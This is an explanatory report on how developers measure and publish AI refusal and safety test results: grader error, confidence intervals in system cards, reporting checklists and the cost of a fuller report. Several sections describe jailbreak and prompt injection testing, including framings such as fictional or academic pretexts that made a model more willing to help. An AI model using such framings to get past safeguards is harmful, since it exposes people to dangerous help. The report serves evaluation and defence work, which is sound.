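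Human annotators also make mistakes. Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, the UK and elsewhere tested two models in ten languages and let human labels override the grader's. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. They recommend clearer guidelines for ambiguous cases, cross-checks between annotators, and testing graders with different models and prompt wordings.

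*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, had 18 bilingual annotators label 3,000 responses, 5% of the total. Their agreement with the grader was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, another scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to borderline cases, but such cases may explain less than the researchers suggest, because giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa only to 0.67.

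Readers also cannot correct the harmful rate using only a kappa of 0.64, because graders with quite different error rates can have the same kappa. They need the grader's true and false positive rates, along with the number of human labels used to estimate each.

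## What developers' safety reports print now

Anthropic and OpenAI now print error figures beside some of their safety rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's top public model until November 9, when the company announced its successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

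Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in two main settings. On the API, the interface through which other businesses build on the model, it had no system prompt. On claude.ai, the consumer site, it had a nearly final version of the system prompt that Anthropic planned to launch with. These are some of the API results, except that the coding test used the system prompt of Anthropic's coding tool:

| Test | What the rate counts | Result | Printed error | Stated size |
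|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, 16 policy areas | Harmless responses | 94.67% | ± 0.73% | None |
| Child safety requests | Harmless responses | 99.90% | ± 0.15% | None |
| Conversations about self-harm | Conversations handled appropriately | 60% | ± 14% | None |
| Election-related requests | Harmless responses | 99.67% | ± 0.66% | 300 prompts |
| Malicious coding requests | Refusals | 90.3% | None | 61 prompts, 10 runs each |
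| Malicious computer tasks | Refusals | 85.71% | None | 112 tasks |

Only the election test has both an error figure and a sample size. For the others, readers get one or the other.

### What "±" means

Anthropic doesn't define "±" in these tables or in the notes beneath them. It could mean one standard error or half the width of a 95% interval, which is about twice as large. The difference matters when two models have close scores, as on the main test of harmful requests, where Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34% (± 0.16%) and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.67% (± 0.15%), a gap of 0.33 percentage points.

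| If "±" is | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 0.22 points | 1.5 | −0.10 to 0.76 points |
| Half of a 95% interval | 0.11 points | 2.9 | 0.11 to 0.55 points |

Under the first reading, chance could easily explain why Sonnet did better, but under the second it almost certainly can't. Both calculations treat the two models' results as independent samples, although the models answered the same kinds of prompts.

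In at least one table, which reports Anthropic's election test, the ± figures must be half-widths of 95% intervals, because they are about twice the standard error. One harmful response in 300 gives a harmless-response rate of 99.67% with a standard error of 0.33 points, and Anthropic prints ± 0.66%. An older model, Claude Fable 5, wrongly declined two of the 300 legitimate requests on claude.ai, which gives a standard error of 0.47 points, and the printed figure is ± 0.93%.

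The self-harm results also suggest that the ± figures are half-widths of 95% intervals, not standard errors. If ± 14% were a standard error, a rate of 60% would imply a test of about 12 conversations. Fable 5.1's 94% on claude.ai would then be impossible, because 11 out of 12 is 92% and 12 out of 12 is 100%. If ± 14% is half of a 95% interval, it implies about 50 conversations, and 94% is 47 out of 50. Anthropic also calls these figures a "margin of error", a term that usually refers to a 95% interval. Sonnet's lead over Opus is therefore probably larger than chance would produce, but readers shouldn't have to work out what ± means to find that out.

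It is unclear why Fable 5.1's API error on the main test is ± 0.73% when the other four models' errors range from ± 0.15% to ± 0.21%. If these are all 95% half-widths for independent responses, Fable 5.1's API result comes from about 3,600 responses and Fable 5's from about 26,000. On the same assumption, Fable 5.1's claude.ai result, which has an error of ± 0.08%, comes from about 28,000 responses.

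The results for individual topics make the larger figure look even odder. Fable 5.1's error on disordered eating alone is ± 0.96%. If the other policy areas were about as large and had similar errors, averaging all 16 would give roughly ± 0.24%. Anthropic may have used fewer prompts for the larger figure, grouped the translations of each request into clusters, or made a misprint. The sample size and a sentence on the method would show which explanation is correct.

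### Perfect scores

Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on child safety is 99.90% ± 0.15%, which puts the upper limit at 100.05%. Opus 5's over-refusal rate on the disordered eating test is 0.01% ± 0.02%, which puts the lower limit below zero. Impossible limits like these are typical of the simple interval, which also explains why Anthropic prints no error beside scores of 0% and 100%.

In the election test, Fable 5.1 was the only one of the five models to score below 100% on the API. Its Wilson interval runs from 98.1% to 99.9%, while the interval for 300 harmless responses out of 300 runs from 98.7% to 100%. The intervals overlap almost entirely, and the scores differ by one response. The printed figures show uncertainty only for Fable 5.1. Anthropic prints the best scores in bold and warns under this table that the ranking ignores the margin of error.

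A perfect score is weaker evidence when the test is smaller. Fable 5 responded appropriately in all 50 self-harm test conversations on claude.ai, while Fable 5.1 failed three of 50, for a score of 94% ± 7%. Two equally good models would differ by at least three failures about a quarter of the time. By the 3/n rule, Fable 5's true failure rate could be as high as 6%.

The error figures may also be too low, because the conversations may not be fully independent. For its test on influence operations, such as running networks of fake accounts, Anthropic wrote 16 scenarios and generated ten conversations from each, with an older Claude model playing the user. If it built the self-harm test the same way, the 50 conversations come from five scenarios. A correlation of 0.3 between conversations from the same scenario would nearly double the error, from 14 points to about 26.

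### Ten runs of 61 prompts

In the coding test, Anthropic gave each model 61 malicious requests, such as requests for malware, and ran each one ten times. Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. (The table lists the first model as Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's name for the same model with fewer safeguards.)

Whether chance could explain that gap depends on how consistently each model responds to the same prompt. If all 610 responses were independent, Fable 5.1's rate would have a 95% margin of error of 2.3 points, and the gap between the two models would be 3.5 standard errors. If each model treated a given prompt the same way in all ten runs, the 610 responses would give only as much information as 61 independent ones, so the margin would be 7.4 points and the gap 1.1 standard errors. The true figures must lie between these extremes, unless pairing the results by prompt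 makes the comparison more precise.

Consistency also determines the risk from persistent users. A user who tries each prompt ten times would get help with about 10% of the list if Fable 5.1 always answers the same six prompts, but with 64% if it answers every prompt 9.7% of the time. Anthropic ran every prompt ten times, so it could distinguish these cases by reporting how many prompts the model answered at least once.

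Anthropic prints refusal rates on the computer-use test to two decimal places, although the test has only 112 tasks and each accounts for about 0.9 percentage points. Fable 5.1's 85.71% is 96 refusals out of 112, with a Wilson interval from 78% to 91%. Opus 5 scored 93.75%. If each model had attempted every task once, that gap would be about two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for significance. But Opus 5's rate is an average over runs with and without "thinking" (lengthy reasoning before the model responds), while Fable 5.1 ran only with thinking on.

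### With and without the system prompt

Printing separate results for the API and claude.ai gives readers a measure of framing sensitivity. On the main test of harmful requests, the two rates differ by 4.86 points, more than six times the larger of the two error figures. The effect varies widely between topics when Fable 5.1 has to behave well throughout a conversation:

| Topic | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai | Change |
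|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 60% ± 14% | 94% ± 7% | +34 points |
| Child safety | 84% ± 6% | 100% | +16 points |
| Elections | 90% ± 5% | 88% ± 6% | −2 points |

The claude.ai results for self-harm would badly mislead a company that builds on the API without a system prompt. Anthropic therefore urges such developers to add their own safeguards. The system prompt didn't improve the election results, which fell by two points, well within the margin of error.

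These two settings are a small sample of the instructions operators might write. The card covers other kinds of framing mainly in prose. Anthropic's policy experts read the transcripts and found that Fable 5.1 seemed somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. In the tests on violent extremism, for example, it was slightly more willing to adopt an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Readers can learn of a weakness from words like "somewhat" and "slightly", but they can't use them to compare it with the next model's.

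Strict grading also affects the main test. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs, including the refusals followed by safer-injection advice mentioned earlier. Anthropic explains this pattern but gives no false positive or false negative rate for the grader alongside the results, so readers can't work out how many of the failed responses (5.33% of the total) would count as harmful under a more lenient standard.

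### Attacks written for older models

OpenAI defines its error figures in one table, which reports results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals around each model's refusal rate.

The attacker models that wrote these prompts were instructed to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the older models' scores and says that those scores don't represent ordinary use. The effect can be large. Suppose two models each resist 90% of all attacks, and their failures are independent. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the first model, that model's refusal rate on the resulting test will be 0% and the second model's will be 90%, although they are equally robust. On a large test, the confidence intervals around both rates would be narrow and wouldn't reveal this bias.

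OpenAI's attackers were probably less selective than that, but the example shows why a comparison with the previous model needs care. OpenAI reports in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with only 50 prompts per model, chance is unlikely to explain the 32.5-point gap. But if the attacks were written to beat the older model, part of the gap could come from how OpenAI built the test.

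A related worry is that Astra learned to resist these particular attackers during training. To check this, OpenAI had a held-out attacker, which produced no training data, write half the prompts in each static test. Even a combined refusal rate therefore limits how low the rate on the held-out half can be. If Astra refuses 96% of all the prompts, it refuses at least 92% of the held-out half, because at worst every failure falls there. Separate rates for the two halves would show directly whether the training generalised.

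OpenAI's worst-case score by number of attempts comes from a separate test in which attackers adapt over a conversation. When attackers get n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. OpenAI also held these attackers out of training.

Anthropic publishes similar figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. The figures come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests where people attack AI models. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For Fable 5, the rates were 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5%.

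Gray Swan faces the same selection problem as OpenAI because its test reuses attacks from contests, and the models targeted in those contests tend to do worse. Anthropic leaves out the targeted models, which makes the remaining comparison fairer but omits results for some older models. The comparison with other companies' models is also uneven because Claude ran with some of its safety filters on, and Anthropic doesn't know what protections the other models had.

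For this test, Anthropic also prints raw counts, so readers can calculate their own intervals. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. Attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 trials (0.06%) with the older model and in four of 5,471 (0.07%) with Fable 5.1 itself, rates that Anthropic calls comparable. The Wilson intervals are 0.01% to 0.34% and 0.03% to 0.19%, so successful attacks are rare with both models, but the rates could still differ severalfold. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the trials come from only 37 scenarios.

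The corresponding figures for Fable 5 are less consistent. Its success rates, split by who answered, are 1.13% and 1.43%, but its overall rate with one attempt is 0.6%. An average of the two rates can't be lower than the smaller one, so the figures must come from different trials or weight the scenarios differently. Printing the counts behind every rate would make such mismatches easy to resolve.

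### "Not statistically significant"

In tests that combine harmful text with images, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content. OpenAI writes that this regression "is not statistically significant" and that performance generally improved. The accompanying text contains no sample size, p-value or interval for the decline.

How reassuring a non-significant result is depends on how large a decline the test could have detected. Suppose the old model handles 97% of requests safely, each model receives its own set of prompts, and the developer uses the usual 5% threshold. These are the smallest true declines that a test would detect 80% of the time:

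| Prompts per model | Smallest decline | New model's safe rate | Increase in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.8 points | 86.2% | 4.6 times as many |
| 300 | 5.2 points | 91.8% | 2.7 times as many |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 94.5% | 1.8 times as many |
| 3,000 | 1.4 points | 95.6% | 1.5 times as many |

With 100 prompts, failures could triple and the developer would still probably find no significant decline, whereas the same finding with 3,000 prompts would be good evidence against any large decline. A reader who doesn't know the number of prompts can't tell which case applies.

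OpenAI's sentence also mentions significance only for the one decline, though some of the improvements might fail the same test. Anthropic is more even-handed in at least one case. When Fable 5.1's filters did slightly better than Opus 5's at letting through legitimate searches for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic described the improvement as "likely within noise".

Mentioning statistical significance is useful because a system card contains dozens of comparisons, and a new model exactly as safe as the old one would score lower on about half of them by chance. Without guidance, readers could mistake any of these lower scores for a decline in safety. An interval for the difference would also help them judge whether chance could explain it.

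Fable 5.1 handled 84% ± 6% of Anthropic's child safety conversations appropriately on the API, compared with 89% ± 5% for its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic describes the results as within the margin of error, which leaves out how large the decline could be. If the two samples are independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 3. The results are compatible with no decline, but the best estimate is that the share handled inappropriately rose from 11% to 16%, an increase of nearly half.

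Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5 comparable overall on self-harm conversations, where they scored 60% and 54%. With about 50 conversations per model, the true change from Mythos 5 to Fable 5.1 could be anywhere from a 13-point fall to a 25-point rise. Anthropic's judgment also draws on an expert review of transcripts, which found specific improvements and one notable weakness. The rates alone show only that the test was too small to tell the models apart.

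Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, uses similar wording. Its summary describes the election results as slightly lower than Opus 5's "but within the margin of error". If each new model is slightly worse than the last and every test is too small to detect the change, a series of cards could report no significant decline even as the total decline becomes substantial. Comparing the newest model with one from several releases earlier on the same test would expose this.

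Even with a precise interval, readers don't know what result would have worried the developer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of system cards, makes this complaint about Anthropic's biological risk tests, which measure dangerous capabilities rather than refusals. In his review of the next card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agrees with the decision to place the new model below the higher risk threshold but asks what score would have crossed it. A developer could answer the same question about refusals by stating in advance the largest fall in the refusal rate it would accept, as in a non-inferiority trial.

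### From one card to the next

Both companies warn against comparing scores between cards. Anthropic notes under most of its safety tables that results for older models differ from those in previous cards because of routine updates to the tests. OpenAI writes that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its latest scores directly with those in earlier cards.

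Anthropic's headline rates are easy to misread because the tests keep changing. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model's harmless response rate was 97.84%. Fable 5.1's is 94.67%, so the share of responses that failed seems to have risen from 2.16% to 5.33%. The Mythos Preview card had already added a category for illegal drugs, split self-harm from disordered eating and merged two categories of child abuse. Anthropic then revised its test conversations about tracking and surveillance for the Sonnet 5 card. For Fable 5.1 it replaced the test on influence operations, and the new grading rules count partial help with a harmful goal as harmful.

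Retesting older models solves much of the problem. The Fable 5.1 card contains new results for four earlier models, including a score of 97.09% for Mythos 5 on the current version of the main test. The failure rate therefore rose from 2.91% for Mythos 5 to 5.33% for Fable 5.1, and changes between cards can't explain the rise. Anthropic took the same approach with an automated attack on its cybersecurity safeguards. It removed two tasks, added seven, upgraded a grader, and reran the test on three older models, eight times each.

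When an older model appears in two cards, its scores can also show how much the test changed. If it scored 98% in its own card and 96.5% in the next, the new version of the test is probably about 1.5 points harder for models of that kind. This assumes that the model itself stayed the same, which isn't always true. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

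Corrections can also change the figures within a single card. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, on September 22 because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A confidence interval would not have accounted for this error. The change log at the top of the card records the revision, so a reader who cites the earlier score can see why it no longer matches.

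Comparisons between companies are harder still. OpenAI's closest equivalent to the harmless response rate is its safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI measures this on conversations chosen because its existing models had handled them poorly. Anthropic uses its own prompts, its own usage policy and a deliberately strict grader. A higher percentage in one company's card therefore doesn't show that its model is safer. Both companies submitted models to Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, where an outside organisation chooses the attacks, but their main figures for harmful requests don't come from a shared test.

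## What a complete report would contain and cost

Developers choose which of these figures to report. Several organisations have published guidance since 2025, but most of it is voluntary, and most of it covers capability tests rather than refusal tests.

### Existing guidance and its legal force

The European Union comes closest to a legal requirement. Its AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in final form on July 10, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert notice), or by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on August 2, 2026.

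Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* points out. A refusal rate is internally valid if it is correct for the test as run, so a grader that misses half the harmful responses would undermine its validity. It is externally valid if it also holds outside the test, which depends on the choice of prompts and framings. It is reproducible if another team could repeat the test and get a similar result, for which they would need the settings and the number of runs. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) suggests practices that may promote all three.

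The Network, made up of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, wrote its guidance for outside evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) announced it in July. The guidance excludes refusal testing, which it groups with adversarial tests of safeguards. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so readers can't use it to judge whether a seven-point fall in a refusal rate is serious.

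Much of the Network's advice would still improve a refusal test. The Network asks for standard errors or intervals, several trials per test item, and a comparison of automated and human grading on a representative sample. Grading should stay the same in every comparison, but how much the prompts can vary depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. A test of framing, for example, changes the prompts but keeps the same grader.

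Evaluators who adjust prompts or settings should do so on items separate from those used for the final result. The Network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for that result as a starting point, which would leave 100 to 150 of 500 prompts. If the model refused 95 of 100, the 95% interval would run from 88.8% to 97.8%. A developer tuning its system prompt to raise refusals would therefore do better to write extra prompts for tuning and keep all 500 for the report.

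The Network built on NIST AI 800-2, the voluntary US draft that the Princeton researchers commented on. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 notice accompanying the draft, describes three parts: choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. (The statistical methods discussed earlier come from a separate report, AI 800-3.) Comments closed on March 31. NIST's news list for the responsible centre, which runs to late November 2026, shows no final version, but it also omits the January draft. The centre has since issued another draft on uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that draft on November 24.

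The most detailed checklist is STREAM, a voluntary standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. On model performance, it must give a representative score, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and results under alternative test conditions. Other criteria cover whether anyone compared an automated grader with people or another grader, and what result would have overturned the developer's conclusions. Developers get credit only for information in the report itself, not for details that appear only in a benchmark's original paper.

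These criteria would suit refusal tests with little change, except the one on graders. A developer can get full credit on that one by reporting a summary statistic such as Cohen's kappa or a rank correlation, but readers can't use either to correct the reported rate of harmful responses for grader error. In McCaslin and colleagues' model answer, experts regrade a random 10% of 1,920 responses. If 3% of the responses in a refusal test were harmful, a sample of that size would contain only about six harmful ones.

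*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the checklist to three reports that predate it, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three companies used a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind printed labelled confidence intervals for it. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% in a format with one correct choice per question. The test's designers later recommended a harder format, in which o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Confidence intervals around the two 59% scores wouldn't have shown that the easier format might have obscured a difference between the models.

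Checklists also need people to fill them in, and many have gone unused. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a tool that assembles a record from existing databases and flags what is missing. By design, it accepts partly completed cards. Two of its automatic checks relate to uncertainty and robustness. One flags results that lack the settings needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature or the prompt template. The other flags results that were produced with different setups or that differ between sources.

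The tool covers about 102,000 results from 635 benchmarks of all kinds. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers could seldom compare a developer's figure with anyone else's. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time.

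### A specimen entry

An entry that answers the main questions about the running example would fit on one page. Suppose the developer sends the 500 harmful requests five times in their original wording. It then sends them once as close paraphrases, once framed as research for a novel, and once in the original wording with its own system prompt. It also sends 500 legitimate requests once in each of the four setups. The entry's first line gives the purpose of the test, because ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, puts that first. All values in both tables are illustrative.

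| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate how often the model declines harmful requests sent as a single message in English |
| Refusal rate | 95.0%; 95% confidence interval 93.1% to 96.4% (Wilson, adjusted for repeated prompts) |
| Size and settings | 500 prompts, 5 runs, 2,500 responses; default temperature; no system prompt |
| Flip rate | 6.0% over five runs (30 prompts) |
| Repeated tries | 8.0% of prompts (40) got past the model at least once in five tries, and 2.0% (10) did so every time |
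| Second grader | Refusal rate of 93.8% on the same 2,500 responses |
| Human check | Harmful help in 60 of the 125 responses graded as non-refusals, and in 3 of 300 graded as refusals |
| Withheld | Prompts and responses, because they could help attackers and end up in training data; an outside institute has seen them and confirms the counts |

| Setup | Refusal rate (95% interval) | Non-refusals that people judged harmful, as a share of all responses | Over-refusal rate (95% interval) |
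|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 95.0% (93.1% to 96.4%) | 2.4% (60 of 2,500) | 5.0% (3.4% to 7.3%) |
| Close paraphrase | 93.6% (91.1% to 95.4%) | 3.0% (15 of 500) | 4.8% (3.2% to 7.0%) |
| Research for a novel | 88.0% (84.9% to 90.6%) | 4.4% (22 of 500) | 3.0% (1.8% to 4.9%) |
| Developer's system prompt | 98.0% (96.4% to 98.9%) | 0.8% (4 of 500) | 7.0% (5.1% to 9.6%) |

The refusal rate varies by seven points across the three wordings, leaving out the system prompt. Most of the extra answers under the novel framing are harmless fiction, as the third column shows.

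For the first interval, treating all 2,500 responses as independent would give 94.1% to 95.8%, about half the correct width. The developer should instead average the five results for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 500 averages. If the 30 inconsistent prompts are spread fairly evenly between one and four refusals out of five, the standard error is 0.84 points. The number of independent prompts that would give the same precision is

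$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\mathrm{SE}^2} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{0.0084^2} \approx 670$$

and the developer uses 670 as n in Wilson's formula. Repeating the test four times therefore adds about as much precision as 170 new prompts would. The repeats are worth having mainly for the flip rate and the line on repeated tries.

The human check covers every non-refusal but only a sample of the refusals. Three harmful responses in a sample of 300 apparent refusals is a rate of 1%, which would mean about 24 among all 2,375. Adding these to the 60 that people found among the non-refusals raises the estimated harmful rate from 2.4% to 3.4%. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson interval for the 1% runs from 0.3% to 2.9%, which puts the harmful rate for these 2,500 responses between 2.7% and 5.2%.

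Splitting the sample this way gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. The standard error of the harmful rate is about 0.5 points, compared with about 0.8 if the annotators had labelled 425 randomly chosen responses. Printing the four counts (60 of 125 and 3 of 300) lets readers redo the calculation.

A developer that claims improvement over an earlier model should add a line giving the earlier model's result on the same prompts, the paired difference and its interval. It should also state the largest fall it decided in advance to accept. For capability tests, McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask developers to report which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they set those limits before running the test. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined specified what would have proved its conclusions wrong.

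### What it would cost

Running 500 prompts five times in each of the four setups produces 500 × 5 × 4 = 10,000 responses, and having two graders score every response requires 20,000 gradings. Testing for over-refusal with 500 legitimate requests in the same way would double both totals.

The specimen is much cheaper because it repeats only the original wording. A developer could save more by running the full list once and using a random subset of 200 prompts for everything else.

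| Design | Responses to harmful requests | Responses to legitimate requests | Gradings by two graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: five runs in all four setups | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Specimen: five runs of the harmful requests in their original wording, one run of everything else | 4,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Subset: one run of both full lists, with repeats and other setups on 200 prompts | 1,900 | 1,100 | 6,000 |

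The subset design's 1,900 responses consist of 500 for the full list, 800 for four repeats of 200 prompts, and 600 for three other setups. The headline rate is nearly as precise as in the specimen, with an interval from 92.7% to 96.6%, but the flip rate is less precise. If 12 of the 200 prompts change label, the flip rate is still 6%, and its interval widens from 4.2–8.4% to 3.5–10.2%.

Using a 200-prompt subset makes the framing results less precise, by an amount that depends on how many prompts change label in each direction. Suppose that, compared with one run of the original wording, the novel framing changes 45 of the 500 prompts from refusal to answer and 10 from answer to refusal. The refusal rate falls by seven points, and the 95% interval for the paired change is a fall of 4.2 to 9.8 points. With 200 prompts and the same proportions, the interval is a fall of 2.5 to 11.5 points,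 so the subset is large enough to show that this framing makes the model refuse less often. Both the subset and the full list would probably miss the paraphrase's 1.4-point effect.

The developer has to choose the 200 prompts at random, ideally within each topic, before looking at any results. Otherwise, part of any change could come from the selection.

This rough budget uses illustrative prices and lengths. Each response takes 1,000 tokens at $25 per million, and each grading takes 1,500 input tokens at $5 per million and 200 output tokens at $25 per million. The specimen would then cost about $150 for responses and $150 for grading. The subset design would cost about $150 in total and the full design about $1,000. If the model used ten times as many tokens per response because it reasoned at length, the responses alone would cost about $1,500 for the specimen and $5,000 for the full design.

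Human labels would be the largest expense at the shorter length. Annotators would label all 227 non-refusals in the specimen and 300 refusals, for a total of 527 responses. If two annotators each spend three minutes on every response and earn $50 an hour, the labeling takes about 53 hours and costs about $2,600. Reducing the number of model responses would therefore save little, and without the human labels the report would have no evidence of how much harm the graders missed.

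Even the specimen includes refusal checks only for the original wording, so its 1% error rate may not apply to stories. Checking 300 refusals in each of the other three setups would add 90 hours and $4,500. A developer with less money could add these checks only for the framing that changed the refusal rate most.

The Network leaves open whether versions of a test that use less computing count as good practice, and which steps evaluators with few resources should take first. For refusal tests, a reasonable minimum would be one run with a labelled interval and a human check of every non-refusal. In the running example, two annotators would need a combined two and a half hours to label 25 of the 500 responses. Evaluators could next test a few framings on a subset, and then add repeated runs. The adaptive methods described earlier could reduce the number of repeats.

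This budget is for single messages. Conversations and tasks with tools need many model calls per run, and people need longer to read the transcripts, so sampling matters more for them.

### Publishing results without the prompts

Evaluators can publish everything in the two specimen tables, along with the number of prompts per topic and the number of separate templates or source requests, while keeping the prompts secret.

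Developers could also release a results file with one row per response. Each row would give an arbitrary prompt number, a broad topic, a template group, the setup, the run and each grader's label, but not the text of the prompt or response. Outsiders could then calculate flip rates and clustered intervals themselves. If a developer kept the same prompt numbers for its next model, they could also compare the two models prompt by prompt.

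Such a file carries some risk. If the prompts come from a public benchmark and the rows follow the benchmark's order, anyone can look up the ten requests that always got past the model. Shuffling the prompt numbers prevents this, as long as every topic contains more than a few prompts. The risk is smaller with a private test, unless the prompts leak.

Some results are sensitive even when published without any prompt text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts the details of biology tests into three levels of disclosure in its *Issue Brief*. High-level findings and study limitations can generally be public, in-depth methods are shared with trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities and private datasets stay private. By that standard, a developer could publish a seven-point fall in refusal rate under fictional framing but withhold a template that nearly always bypasses refusals,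 at least until it has fixed the problem.

Deciding whether to publish the grader's instructions is harder, because readers need the exact wording to reproduce a rate, but developers could train models against them. The developer could publish its definition of harm and the results of the human check, and give the exact instructions to an outside evaluator.

STREAM lets a developer withhold details without losing credit if the developer states what it left out and confirms that an independent party, such as a government AI institute, has received the material, and if that party adds its own statement. The same rule would work here. The independent party should state what it checked, since it could receive 500 prompts without reading them. Rerunning the test would be stronger evidence than reading the prompts.

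McCaslin and colleagues also want at least one example question with an answer, redacted if necessary, and a note on whether it is typical. Reed and colleagues found no such example in any of the three reports. One typical prompt from a list of 500 would reveal little to an attacker, but it would show readers whether "harmful request" means a blunt demand for a weapon or an ambiguous question about medicines.
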